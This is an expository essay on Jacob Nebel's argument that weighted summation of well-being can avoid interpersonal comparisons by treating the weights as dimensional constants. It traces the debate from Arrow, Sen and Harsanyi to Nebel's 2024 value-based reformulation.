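# Jacob M. Nebel on aggregation without interpersonal comparisons of well-being

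## Arrow, Harsanyi and Sen: the problem from 1950 to 1998

Jacob M. Nebel is a philosopher at Princeton University who works on value theory. He took his doctorate at New York University in 2019, according to PhilPeople, and much of his work since then deals with how the well-being of many people determines which outcome is better overall. Most policies help some people and harm others. One way to judge them is to add up the gains and subtract the losses, perhaps giving some people more weight than others. The usual objection is that this requires comparing one person's well-being, or gain in well-being, with another's, and many economists have doubted that such interpersonal comparisons make sense. In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Nebel (2021) argues that someone who shares this doubt does not have to give up the sum.

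Doubt about interpersonal comparisons comes most naturally to people who think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Her preferences rank outcomes for her, but they give no obvious common measure for comparing her gains with anyone else's. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, count this as an important objection to preference-based theories of well-being. If Nebel is right, a defender of such a theory could concede the objection and still weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

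### Arrow's theorem

The modern form of the problem dates from 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn the preferences of several people into one collective ranking. Majority voting, the obvious candidate, fails because it doesn't always produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three voters who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the collective preference is circular.

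Condorcet had found that circle in 1785. Arrow's innovation was to start from conditions that any acceptable procedure should meet and ask which procedures meet them. The procedure must produce a ranking, possibly with ties, whatever the individuals prefer. Weak Pareto requires that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives requires that the collective ranking of two alternatives depend only on how the individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, meaning that there is one person such that whenever she prefers one alternative to another, society does too.

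Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings, not the strength of their preferences. He left out strength of preference deliberately because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's, and so he saw no way for a procedure to use that information.

### Sen's extension

The impossibility may arise because individual rankings provide too little information. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen built a framework for testing this explanation. He replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to alternatives that are better for that person. A profile is a list of utility functions, one for each person. A social welfare functional is a rule that gives an overall ranking of the alternatives for every profile.

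Some of the information in a numerical scale may not represent anything real. If the Celsius temperature of one object is twice that of another, it does not follow that the first is twice as hot, since the ratio is different in Fahrenheit. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales, which makes both scales cardinal. Social choice theorists apply the same test to well-being through invariance conditions, which require the overall ranking to stay the same under specified transformations of the profile. The rationale is that a sensible rule will treat two profiles alike if they differ only in ways that represent nothing real.

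Suppose that each person's well-being can be measured on a cardinal scale but cannot be compared with anyone else's. The zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, and no one's unit is tied to anyone else's. So if one profile of utilities can be turned into another by multiplying each person's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, with numbers that may differ between people, both profiles must yield the same overall ranking. Nebel calls this requirement Intrapersonal Cardinal Invariance.

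Sen showed that a rule with this property does no better than Arrow's, because a cardinal scale conveys no more about two alternatives on their own than their order. If a person's utilities for x and y are 10 and 4, for example, an order-preserving change to her scale might turn them into 3 and 1. Dividing by three and subtracting one third would have the same effect on these two numbers. Such a rescaling always exists, because a straight line runs through any two points, and this one slopes upward as long as the order is preserved.

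We can rescale everyone's utilities in this way. The invariance condition requires the rescaled profile to have the same overall ranking as the original. The rescaled profile also agrees with the stretched profile on x and y, so by Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, the overall ranking of x and y must be the same for both. Stretching the scales therefore doesn't change the ranking of x and y. Since x and y could be any pair, only the order of each person's utilities can matter. This returns us to Arrow's setting, so there must again be a dictator.

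A cardinal scale expresses the size of a difference in well-being by comparing it with another difference. With two alternatives and one person, there is only one difference. Independence rules out using a third alternative for the comparison, and the invariance condition rules out using another person's gain. Sen and most later writers concluded that the way out of Arrow's theorem is to allow interpersonal comparisons.

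### Harsanyi's theorem and his claim for it

Fifteen years before Sen's extension, the economist John Harsanyi had published a result that seems to point the other way. His setting includes risk. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability one. Harsanyi wrote about the preferences of individuals and of society. Nebel restates the theorem in terms of which lotteries are better for each person and which are better overall, so that the preference version becomes one interpretation among others. For a fixed population the premises are these:

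1. For each person i there is a utility function uᵢ that assigns higher numbers to lotteries that are better for her, and the number for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its outcomes: uᵢ(p) = p₁uᵢ(x₁) + … + pₘuᵢ(xₘ).
2. There is a function W that represents the overall ranking of lotteries in the same way.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for each person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is Strong Pareto.

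Harsanyi proved that there are then positive numbers k₁, …, kₙ, the weights, such that for every lottery p

W(p) = k₁u₁(p) + … + kₙuₙ(p).

In outline, the proof starts with Strong Pareto, which implies that two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the first premise implies that each person's utility for the coin toss is the average of her utilities for the two lotteries, and the second implies that W's value for the coin toss is the average of its values for the two lotteries. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. Strong Pareto also implies that the weights are positive.

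None of the premises involves a comparison between people. Harsanyi concluded in 1978 that rationality and the Pareto requirement lead to utilitarianism "even if interpersonal utility comparisons are not admitted", and he repeated the point in 1979. The weights may be unequal, which departs from the classical utilitarian idea that everybody counts for one, but Nebel sets that worry aside. The harder puzzle is how to weigh and add different people's well-being when nobody can compare it.

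Suppose that a move from y to x raises Ann's utility by 3 and lowers Bob's by 2, and that both weights are 1. The weighted sum changes by plus 1, so x is better. If we double every number on Bob's scale and leave Ann's alone, his loss becomes 4, the sum changes by minus 1, and y is better. If Ann's and Bob's well-being are not comparable, the doubling changed only the notation, yet it reversed the ranking. A weighted sum with fixed weights therefore violates Intrapersonal Cardinal Invariance. Harsanyi granted that cardinal utilities are not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, and he appears to have accepted Arrow's conditions, so he could not dismiss the conflict.

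Strictly speaking, Harsanyi's original theorem avoids this problem because he worked with a single profile. If Bob's utility numbers double, one can halve Bob's weight and recover the old ranking, since the theorem establishes only that some weights exist for whatever utility functions one has chosen. But as the economist John Weymark remarked in 1991, society then behaves as if it had changed how it aggregates merely because someone adopted new numbers. Nebel adds that people's preferences can really change, and that a rule for comparing alternatives should be able to handle such changes.

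### Does the sum add up well-being at all?

Sen had another complaint, which Weymark developed. Even if W is a sum of utilities, these are numbers chosen to predict or guide choices between lotteries, and nothing in Harsanyi's premises makes them a measure of well-being. Nebel illustrates the objection with four alternatives and two utility functions for the same person, the second of which is the square of the first:

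| Alternative | u | v = u² |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 |
| x | 3 | 9 |
| y | 4 | 16 |
| z | 5 | 25 |

Both columns put the alternatives in the same order, but the step from w to x is larger than the step from y to z on the u scale (2 against 1) and smaller on the v scale (8 against 9). At most one of the columns can measure how much better one alternative is for this person than another, and the premises do not determine which.

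If v is the true measure, Harsanyi's formula becomes W(p) = k₁√v₁(p) + … + kₙ√vₙ(p). The step from w to x, 8 units of well-being, adds 2 to the square root, while the step from y to z, 9 units, adds only 1. A gain then counts for less the better off its recipient already is. This view is called prioritarianism. It is a rival of utilitarianism, and Harsanyi's theorem is equally compatible with both.

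Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not pick out one quantitative scale among the several that give the same order, so Harsanyi was free to define it by expected utility, and the dispute is verbal. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply on his behalf. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being and whose ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, the extended ranking is also given by a weighted sum of expected-utility numbers. Given continuity and enough variety in people's utilities, two such sums can order outcomes the same way only if each person's numbers in one are a linear rescaling of that person's numbers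 in the other. The expected-utility numbers therefore measure well-being.

Neither reply helps much with Nebel's question, because Greaves sets aside comparisons between persons, while the utilitarian imagined by Fleurbaey and Mongin adds up different people's well-being from the start.

Nebel closes the gap with an extra premise, Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which he takes from the philosopher John Broome and attributes to Harsanyi. On this hypothesis, one lottery is better for a person than another if and only if it gives her more expected well-being. In the table, an even chance of w or z has a u value of 3, so it is as good for this person as x for certain. If v measured her well-being, the gamble would have an expected well-being of 13 but be no better for her than a sure 9. Bernoulli's Hypothesis rules that out, so u must be the column that measures her well-being.

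It also gives meaning to ratios. If gᵢ(p) is how good p is for person i, a quantity and not a number, then

[gᵢ(p) − gᵢ(q)] / [gᵢ(r) − gᵢ(s)] = [uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)] / [uᵢ(r) − uᵢ(s)].

The improvement from w to x really is twice the improvement from y to z. All of this concerns one person at a time.

The hypothesis is a substantial assumption that does not follow from the axioms of expected utility. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, thought that only a normative claim could connect the two ideas, and noted that the experimental evidence mostly counts against expected-utility numbers as a measure of how strongly people prefer things. Still, Harsanyi did regard those numbers as measuring how much things matter to a person, so Nebel is not attributing to him a view he didn't hold.

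### Broome: comparability as a premise

Given Bernoulli's Hypothesis, the utilities measure each person's well-being, and the puzzle about comparisons returns. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome answers that Harsanyi assumed comparability without noticing. The second premise implies that the overall ranking is complete, meaning that of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. In some pairs, one lottery is better for one person and worse for another. Broome held that if these people's well-being were not comparable, the ranking would have gaps at those pairs.

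Nebel answers with two rules that rank every pair of alternatives without comparing different people's well-being. Under majority rule, one alternative is better than another if it is better for more people, and the two are equally good if the numbers are equal. Under a serial dictatorship, the ranking follows person 1's good unless the alternatives are equally good for her, in which case it follows person 2's, and so on. Both rules assign moral importance to people's gains and losses, but the majoritarian need not think that all gains are the same size, and the dictatorship does not depend on the dictator having more at stake than the others.

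Both rules violate other premises of Harsanyi's. Majority rule can produce cycles, as Arrow's predecessors knew, and a serial dictatorship is discontinuous, since the tiniest gain to person 1 outweighs any loss to person 2. The examples therefore show that completeness alone does not imply comparability, but they leave open whether it does when combined with the other premises. In 1994 Mongin agreed with Broome that the premises assume comparability somewhere, but he could not attribute the assumption to completeness in particular. He thought it could equally come from transitivity or from the decision to start with utility functions.

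Broome also argued for a stronger conclusion than Harsanyi's, that one lottery is better than another if and only if the unweighted sum of the differences in people's well-being is positive. He first absorbed the weights into the scales by defining vᵢ = kᵢuᵢ, a permissible rescaling of each uᵢ, so that W = v₁ + … + vₙ. By Bernoulli's Hypothesis, each vᵢ measures person i's good, so he concluded that the sum of the vᵢ measures the total of people's good.

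Nebel objects that no single view about comparisons makes both steps valid. If well-being is not comparable between people, the second step fails. One can always find scales of height, mass and time on which the numbers for your height and mass add up to the number for your age, but your age is not the sum of your height and mass, because there is no such sum.

Suppose instead that well-being is comparable and that the original functions uᵢ measure it in a common unit. The first step then fails whenever the weights differ. Nebel's analogy is a pile of two apples and ten oranges. If each apple has a mass of 150 grams and each orange 200 grams, the pile has a mass of 2,300 grams. If we measure apples in half-grams and oranges in tenths of a gram, one apple gets the number 300 and one orange gets 2,000, which also add up to 2,300. The rescaling removes the weights of two and ten, but the two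 numbers are no longer in a common unit, so it would be absurd to infer that the pile has the mass of one apple and one orange.

This objection seems decisive against the derivation. It does not touch the weighted sum, which is all that Nebel wants to keep.

### Mongin and d'Aspremont: comparability as a conclusion

Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont took a different view in their 1998 survey, "Utility Theory and Ethics". Nebel reports that they read the possibility of interpersonal comparisons as a surprising conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem rather than an assumption he made. Harsanyi himself, however, held that the theorem does not depend on such comparisons being possible.

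Their case rests on the version of the theorem that Mongin had proved four years earlier. Mongin moved Harsanyi's premises into Sen's framework, where a single rule has to handle every profile of expected-utility functions, and added Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. If the weights varied between profiles, two profiles would give everyone the same utilities for some pair of lotteries but lead to different rankings of that pair, which would violate Independence. The same weights must therefore apply to every profile, so one can no longer halve Bob's weight whenever his numbers double. These weights are unique except that one may multiply all of them by the same positive number.

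Mongin also showed which comparisons the rule depends on. One axiom of expected utility, also called independence, concerns mixtures. If p is at least as good as q, then a half chance of p is at least as good as a half chance of q, provided that the other half of each lottery is the same. Mixing in this way halves each person's difference in utility between p and q. Assuming that the overall ranking depends only on people's utilities, Mongin proved that the axiom is equivalent to requiring the ranking to stay the same when we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a constant to each person's utilities, which can differ from person to person.

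The free constants make it meaningless to compare how well off two people are, but the common multiplier preserves the ratio of Ann's gain to Bob's loss. Utilitarians use exactly this kind of comparison. Mongin concluded that anyone who accepts the axioms in effect believes that a certain kind of utility comparison is possible, and only that kind.

Introducing lotteries does not weaken Sen's impossibility result for the sceptic about comparisons either. Sen's own proof stretched utility scales in arbitrary ways, and a stretched function may no longer be an expected-utility function, so the proof might not carry over to profiles that contain only expected-utility functions. Mongin proved that even for these profiles, Strong Pareto, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and invariance under separate rescalings together produce a dictator. Harsanyi's premises rule out a dictator because they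 give every person a positive weight, so they contradict these three conditions.

The argument is that if one person's gains were not comparable with another's, rescaling their utilities separately would change nothing real, so the overall ranking would have to stay the same. But under the many-profile form of Harsanyi's premises, the ranking does change, so the gains must be comparable. Bernoulli's Hypothesis makes this argument more persuasive because utility differences now represent differences in well-being. The formula seems to require multiplying Ann's gain by one number and Bob's loss by another, then adding the results. A multiple of Ann's gain is still an amount of Ann's well-being, and adding it to an amount of Bob's makes no sense unless the two are comparable.

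Someone who wants to keep the weighted sum and deny interpersonal comparisons can therefore attack only the first step of the argument, from "not comparable" to "invariant under separate rescaling". Nebel does so by treating the weights as dimensional constants, which are fixed quantities with units, like the speed of light.

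## Nebel's argument of 2021: weights that carry units

The idea comes from Nebel's *Utils and Shmutils* (2021), a review of a textbook by the legal scholar Matthew Adler on judging policies by their effects on well-being. In Adler's method, a measure assigns each person in an outcome a number for how well her life goes, and a rule ranks the resulting lists of numbers. Adler assumes that different people's well-being is comparable and has a ratio scale, on which ratios of amounts are meaningful and only the unit is arbitrary, as with mass. He infers that multiplying every number in two lists by the same positive factor cannot change which list is better. Otherwise the ranking would depend on whether one measures well-being in "utils" or in some other unit, "shmutils", which would be like changing one's mind about two job offers on seeing the salaries in cents instead of dollars.

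Nebel agrees that the unit must not matter but denies that Adler's requirement follows. Suppose a theory ranks outcomes by total well-being but gives extra weight to well-being below a sufficient level of 50 utils. In one outcome Ann and Bob have 45 utils each, and in another Ann has 60 and Bob 30. The totals are equal, but the theory prefers the first outcome, because in the second Bob has 15 fewer utils, all below the level, and Ann has 15 more, 10 of them above it. If everyone's well-being doubles, the outcomes become 90 and 90 against 120 and 60. Nobody is then below 50, so the theory ranks the outcomes equally. Its ranking changes because people's lives have changed. Halving the unit produces the same four numbers without changing anyone's life, but the sufficient level becomes 100 of the new units, so the theory still prefers the first outcome.

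Adler's requirement treats these two cases alike because his rule works on numbers without units. Sen noticed in 1977 that his own framework could not distinguish an increase in everyone's well-being from a change to a smaller unit of measurement.

Nebel's remedy is to apply the rule to quantities such as 2 utils, not to numbers such as 2. Physics already does this. In the law that force equals mass times acceleration, "mass" stands for a quantity such as 5 kilograms, and such quantities don't behave like numbers. With masses of 5, 2 and 3 kilograms, one can compute 5 × 2 + 3 = 13, but the same calculation in grams gives 10,003,000. Neither result represents anything, because adding a mass to the square of a mass makes no sense. Physicists call mass, length and time dimensions. Jalloh (2024), in *Metaphysics and Convention in Dimensional Analysis, 1914–1917*, states the principle of dimensional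 homogeneity, which requires the terms on both sides of an adequate equation to have the same dimension. If well-being is a quantity, the sufficient level must be one too. It is 50 utils, not the number 50, which makes it a dimensional constant.

In Adler's case, everyone's well-being has the same unit. Nebel, in his paper on aggregation, applies the idea to the sceptic's case, in which each person's well-being has its own unit.

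### Luce's Principle

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a general restriction on scientific laws. A law gives the value of an output y for some inputs, so that y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). A rescaling of any of these variables is admissible if the new numbers represent the same facts as the old ones. According to Luce's Principle, admissible rescalings of the inputs may lead only to an admissible rescaling of the output. For any admissible φ₁, …, φₙ, there must be an admissible ψ such that

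ψ(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = f(φ₁(x₁), …, φₙ(xₙ)).

The formula for the area of a rectangle meets this condition. If we switch length from metres to centimetres and leave width in metres, every area number becomes a hundred times larger, which only changes the unit of area.

Now let the inputs be people's utilities and the output be social welfare, W. If well-being is cardinal but not comparable between people, rescaling each person's utilities separately is admissible. By Luce's Principle, this may change W only by an admissible rescaling, which must at least preserve the order of the alternatives. So the overall ranking stays the same, as Intrapersonal Cardinal Invariance requires. Mongin and d'Aspremont need this step to conclude from Harsanyi's theorem that people's gains are comparable.

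Researchers in other fields still take the same step. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), which deals with traffic control, expresses the designer's view of interpersonal comparisons as an invariance requirement. If costs are cardinal and not comparable, the ranking of outcomes must stay the same when each agent's costs are rescaled separately. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) applies similar reasoning to games. The price of anarchy measures how far a system falls short of its best possible performance when its users pursue their own interests. In one example, rescaling a single player's utility changes this figure if social welfare is the sum of utilities, but not if it is their product. The paper concludes that the degree of comparability determines which social welfare formulas are admissible. If Nebel is right, the example counts only against sums whose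 numerical weights stay fixed when the scales change. A designer may still have a practical reason to prefer a formula that needs no constants, but that is not the reason the paper gives.

Luce's Principle fails for some ordinary physical laws. Nebel takes his counterexample from a criticism of Luce that William Rozeboom published in 1962. Some radioactive material has an initial mass of 10 kilograms, and its mass in kilograms after t minutes is

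m(t) = 10e^(−t/2).

This gives about 3.68 kilograms after two minutes and 1.35 after four. If we measure time in seconds and keep the same formula, the inputs become 120 and 240, and the results become 10e^(−60) and 10e^(−120). To account for the difference, a change in the unit of mass would have to multiply the old result by e^(−59) at two minutes and by e^(−118) at four, and no single change of unit does both. Anyone who insisted on the principle would have to say either that nothing can decay exponentially or that the minute is the only correct unit of time.

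The trouble comes from the 2 in the exponent, which looks like a number but represents an amount of time. Written for quantities, the law is

m(t) = (10 kg) × e^(−t/(2 minutes)).

Anyone who switches from minutes to seconds must convert both t and the constant, which becomes 120 seconds. After two minutes the exponent is −120/120 = −1, the same as before.

Luce accepted the criticism in 1962 and limited his principle to laws without dimensional constants. In ethics, the inference from "not comparable" to "invariant under separate rescaling" likewise needs the premise that the overall ranking depends on no dimensional constants. This part of Nebel's argument seems conclusive to me, though it leaves open whether ethics contains any such constants.

 

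### Quantity-Weighted Summation

Nebel represents the absence of interpersonal comparisons by treating Ann's well-being and Bob's as quantities of different dimensions, like mass and volume. Nobody can add a mass to a volume or say which is greater, but the two can jointly determine a third quantity, such as a price. Suppose that a dealer prices cars at $10 per kilogram plus $500 per cubic metre. A car of 1,500 kilograms and 10 cubic metres costs $15,000 + $5,000 = $20,000. A car of 1,400 kilograms and 14 cubic metres costs $14,000 + $7,000 = $21,000. The second car's extra 4 cubic metres add $2,000 to the price and its missing 100 kilograms subtract only $1,000, yet 4 cubic metres is not more than 100 kilograms. The dealer's two rates are dimensional constants that convert mass and volume into money. If he starts weighing cars in grams, his rate becomes one cent per gram and the prices stay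 the same.

Nebel's rule, Quantity-Weighted Summation, has a similar structure. It assigns each person i a positive constant kᵢ, which is an amount of that person's own well-being. One lottery, p, is then better than another, q, if and only if

[g₁(p) − g₁(q)]/k₁ + … + [gₙ(p) − gₙ(q)]/kₙ > 0.

As before, gᵢ(p) is how good p is for person i. Harsanyi's formula multiplies this by a number kᵢ, but here kᵢ is an amount of person i's well-being, and we divide by it. The larger kᵢ is, the less a given gain to that person counts. Because each fraction divides one amount of a person's well-being by another, it is a pure number and can be added to the fractions for other people.

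Nebel's rule adds pure numbers, unlike the car dealer, who adds amounts of money. This is because Nebel assumes only an overall ranking of lotteries. If overall goodness were also a quantity, each weight could be a rate at which a person's well-being adds to it, like a price per kilogram.

Suppose that moving from q to p gives Ann a gain of 4 on her scale and Bob a loss of 5 on his, and that the constants are 2 for Ann and 5 for Bob. The sum is 4/2 − 5/5 = 2 − 1 = 1, so p is better. Now make Bob's unit ten times smaller. His loss and his constant both become 50, so the sum is still 1. With fixed numerical weights of 1/2 and 1/5, the sum would become 2 − 10 = −8, and q would count as better only because the notation changed.

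The right answer is −8 if Bob's unit stays the same and his loss really is ten times larger. The loss is then 50 and the constant is still 5, so the sum is 2 − 10 = −8. Nebel's rule can therefore rank the options differently depending on whether Bob's unit shrinks or all his gains and losses grow tenfold, while Intrapersonal Cardinal Invariance would require the same ranking in both cases.

In general, if we multiply person i's utilities by a positive number aᵢ, we must multiply the number for kᵢ by aᵢ too, so the fraction stays the same. Any constant we add to the scale cancels when we subtract. This also answers Weymark's complaint that society seems to change how it aggregates whenever someone adopts new utility numbers. New utility numbers for Bob change the number that expresses his weight without changing the weight itself, just as the speed of light doesn't change when we express it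 in miles per second.

The rule needs one substantial assumption about well-being, that ratios between a person's own gains and losses are meaningful. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2024) concedes that his earlier work took for granted that amounts of well-being can be added, multiplied and divided like other quantities, and that this is not obvious. The concession is only a limited problem for Quantity-Weighted Summation, because Bernoulli's Hypothesis supplies the ratios that the rule uses. But someone who rejects that hypothesis needs another reason to think the ratios are meaningful.

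The constants may also seem suspicious. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel grants that it may count against a theory to posit constants that we have no independent reason to believe in. But he thinks simplicity is only one consideration, and he points out that physicists accept a gravitational constant because their best law of gravity requires it. The comparison is limited, because physicists can measure the gravitational constant, while no experiment would reveal how much of Bob's well-being should go into the denominator.

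### A comparison in disguise?

Nebel answers the objection that dividing by the constants puts everyone's gains on a common scale and so compares them. In the example, the division gives 2 for Ann's gain and 1 for Bob's loss, and p is better because 2 is more than 1. He says that the 2 is the ratio of Ann's gain to a constant amount of her well-being, not an amount of her well-being, just as t/(2 minutes) is a number and not a time.

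Comparing such ratios does not make the quantities themselves comparable. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves at about one ten-millionth of the speed of light. A 75-kilogram person has 1.25 times the mass of a 60-kilogram person. The second ratio is far larger, but it doesn't follow that the mass is greater than the velocity. If comparing ratios were enough to make quantities comparable, anyone who accepted a cardinal scale for each person would already be committed to interpersonal comparisons, and the position that Sen set out to study could not exist.

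That answers the objection in its simple form. But Nebel's rule treats 2 of Ann's units as exactly offsetting 5 of Bob's, whereas nothing depends on whether a ratio of speeds exceeds a ratio of masses. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome suggested that judging whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's determines which benefit is greater. On this view, anyone who accepts the constants has accepted a comparison of gains.

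Nebel would resist this by distinguishing the size of a gain from its moral importance. One can hold that a benefit to one person matters more than a benefit to another without holding that it is larger. The distinction is most plausible on a preference-based theory of well-being, where how strongly someone prefers something has no obvious conceptual link to how much moral weight that preference deserves. A sceptic can therefore accept the constants without contradiction, but her reasons for scepticism will determine whether she wants to. If she doubts that anything could make one trade-off between Ann and Bob more correct than another, she will have the same doubt about the constants.

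The reply also assumes that Ann's and Bob's well-being really have different dimensions. Many physicists and philosophers think that dimensions are only a device for tracking changes of unit. *In Defence of Dimensions* (Jacobs 2024) explains that one can eliminate the dimension of length by measuring distances in units of time, so that a light-year counts as a year and velocity becomes a pure number. One could do the same with Nebel's constants by stipulating that 2 of Ann's units and 5 of Bob's are the same amount of a single quantity. The rule would then look like ordinary utilitarianism with equal weights, and it would rank every pair of lotteries as before.

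Jacobs himself believes that there are facts about whether two quantities have the same dimension. He argues that dimensional analysis explains how physical quantities depend on one another, but only if we assign them certain dimensions. It is unclear whether anything in the theory of well-being could support a similar argument, but Nebel's reply does not need one. Someone who chose constants of 2 and 10 would arrive at a different common unit by the same stipulation, and nothing about Ann's and Bob's well-being would show which unit was right. A sceptic can regard both units as conventions that follow from a choice of weights, and deny that either shows whose gain is larger.

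### Is the rule utilitarian?

Harsanyi said that his theorem leads to a utilitarian ethic. Nebel admits that Quantity-Weighted Summation does not rank lotteries by total well-being, since without interpersonal comparisons there is no such total. But he notes that a sum with unequal numerical weights doesn't either, and that his rule keeps two characteristic features of utilitarianism. Each person makes a separate contribution to the sum, and an extra unit of her well-being adds the same amount however well off she is. He thinks it is a verbal question whether this is enough to call the rule utilitarian. He claims that people who accept Harsanyi's premises and reject interpersonal comparisons should accept the rule, not that utilitarians had it in mind all along.

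The reply works against critics who held that Harsanyi could not get a weighted sum without interpersonal comparisons. It is less satisfying for anyone drawn to utilitarianism by its impartiality. If well-being is comparable, a utilitarian can require k₁, …, kₙ to be equal, which gives the ordinary unweighted sum. If it is not comparable, Nebel points out, the constants can be neither equal nor unequal, any more than the gravitational constant can equal the speed of light. A sceptic about comparisons therefore cannot say that the rule gives Ann's well-being more weight than Bob's, or that it gives them the same weight. Mill's requirement that everybody count for one has no meaning for her, at least as a requirement about amounts of well-being.

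## From 2021 to 2024: the escape from Arrow's theorem and its price

Quantity-Weighted Summation has no dictator and requires no interpersonal comparisons, so it looks like a counterexample to the lesson that Sen and most later writers drew from Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem. But Nebel points out that his rule violates the usual form of Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. This condition says that if two profiles assign the same utilities to a pair of alternatives, the overall ranking of that pair must be the same in both.

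### A tie that should break

Suppose Ann's constant is one unit on her scale and Bob's is one unit on his. Lottery p has a utility of 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, and lottery q has 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Moving from q to p gives a sum of 1/1 − 1/1 = 0, so the two are equally good. Now suppose the difference between p and q becomes a thousand times larger for Ann, and we measure her well-being in a unit a thousand times larger. Her utilities are still 1 and 0. Her constant is the same amount of well-being as before, but it equals 1/1000 in the new unit. The sum is now 1/(1/1000) − 1 = 999, so p is better. Independence requires a tie, because all four utilities are unchanged.

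Nebel thinks this violation is harmless. The reason for accepting Independence is that the ranking of p and q should depend only on how good p and q are for each person. In the example, that is what changed, and no third alternative affects the ranking. Someone might object that a constant is itself a difference in well-being, so the ranking of p and q does depend on some other pair of alternatives. Nebel replies that the constant need not be the difference between any particular alternatives. He contrasts it with a proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier, who divided each person's gain by the largest gain she could get. There, a new and better alternative increases the divisor and can change the ranking of two old ones, which Independence is supposed to prevent.

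The diagnosis comes from Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*. They imagine two people whose well-being is comparable. Alternative x gives them 40 and 70, and y gives them 50 and 50. The rule ranks alternatives by total well-being unless someone falls below a minimum of 25, in which case it favours the alternative whose worst-off person is better off. So x wins by 110 to 100. If everyone's well-being halves, x gives 20 and 35 and y gives 25 and 25. Now y wins, because x leaves someone below the minimum. If we then halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. Nobody's life has changed since y won, so y should still win, but Independence requires the original verdict for x. The condition prevents the rule from responding to a real change in well-being when a change of scale cancels it out in the numbers.

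Hedden and Nebel (2024) argue in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that Independence is plausible only if the same number always stands for the same amount, whereas invariance conditions are plausible only if it can stand for different amounts. Sen's proof uses both, despite this conflict. It first rescales Ann's utilities for x and y from 10 and 4 to 3 and 1, on the assumption that only the notation changes. It then applies Independence to every profile in which her utilities are 3 and 1, as if those numbers had a fixed meaning.

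Morreau and Weymark repair the framework by pairing each profile with a scale for each person, which includes an interpretation of her numbers. Their version of Independence applies only between profiles that use the same scales, and their invariance conditions apply only when the numbers and the scales change together. For one set of scales, we can then choose any ranking that meets the other conditions and use invariance to translate it to other sets. They point out that this allows rules that respond to more than one person's well-being even if well-being is ordinal and not comparable. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the interpretation of the numbers adds information that people's preferences don't contain.

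Nebel makes a similar repair by letting profiles assign amounts of well-being instead of numbers. Two profiles agree about p only if p is exactly as good for each person in one as in the other. In the example with Ann and Bob, the two profiles assign Ann different amounts, so the restated Independence condition does not apply and the tie may break. The condition still keeps each person's weight the same in every profile, which is what Mongin needed it for.

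With this change, Quantity-Weighted Summation meets Arrow's demands. It ranks the alternatives for every profile, ranks an alternative above another if it is better for everyone, has no dictator, and ranks any two alternatives only by how good they are for each person. Nebel concludes that Sen confused a person's well-being with the numbers that represent it, much like the mistake Sen found in Harsanyi. This criticism of Sen's proof seems right. But the repaired rule relies on facts that a sceptic may doubt, since it must make sense to say that Ann has the same amount of well-being in two profiles, or a thousand times more in one than in the other.

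### Values in place of numbers

The 2021 repair was only a sketch, and Nebel did not think Morreau and Weymark's framework could simply replace it. Morreau and Weymark compare utilities to school grades, whose meaning a rubric can fix, but it is unclear what would do the same for well-being. Their scales also contain only an ordering of the numbers, which is not enough to determine whether ratios of gains are meaningful. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel therefore removes the numbers and works with what they represent.

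Nebel calls the degree to which something is good for a person its value for her. Everyone shares one set of values if well-being is comparable between people; otherwise, each person has her own set, and no two sets overlap. A value structure specifies how the values relate to one another. In the poorest structure without comparisons, each person's values are ordered, but nothing relates one person's values to another's.

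A theorist can thus exclude interpersonal comparisons by leaving them out of the structure, without an invariance condition. The philosopher Isaac Levi had observed that such a condition could not define the absence of comparisons. Someone who thinks that people's well-being is comparable, but that the comparisons are morally irrelevant, might accept the same condition as a sceptic about comparability.

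A cardinal scale needs a richer structure, which orders the steps between a person's values by size. Two steps combine if one starts where the other ends, so the step from c to b and the step from b to a make up the step from c to a. The axioms let us halve any step and copy it elsewhere on the scale. The ratio of a large step to a small one is then the number of copies of the small step that fill the large one, with fractions and limits where no whole number fits. Nebel uses these ratios to restate his rule as Interval-Weighted Summation. Let vᵢ and wᵢ be the values of two alternatives for person i, let vᵢwᵢ be the step from wᵢ to vᵢ, and let κᵢ be a constant positive step between two of her values. The first alternative is at least as good as the second if and only if

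(v₁w₁ : κ₁) + … + (vₙwₙ : κₙ) ≥ 0,

where the colon stands for a ratio. This version doesn't mention lotteries, so the ratios no longer depend on Bernoulli's Hypothesis. Its defender must still explain what makes one step larger than another, and Nebel suggests strength of preference as one possibility.

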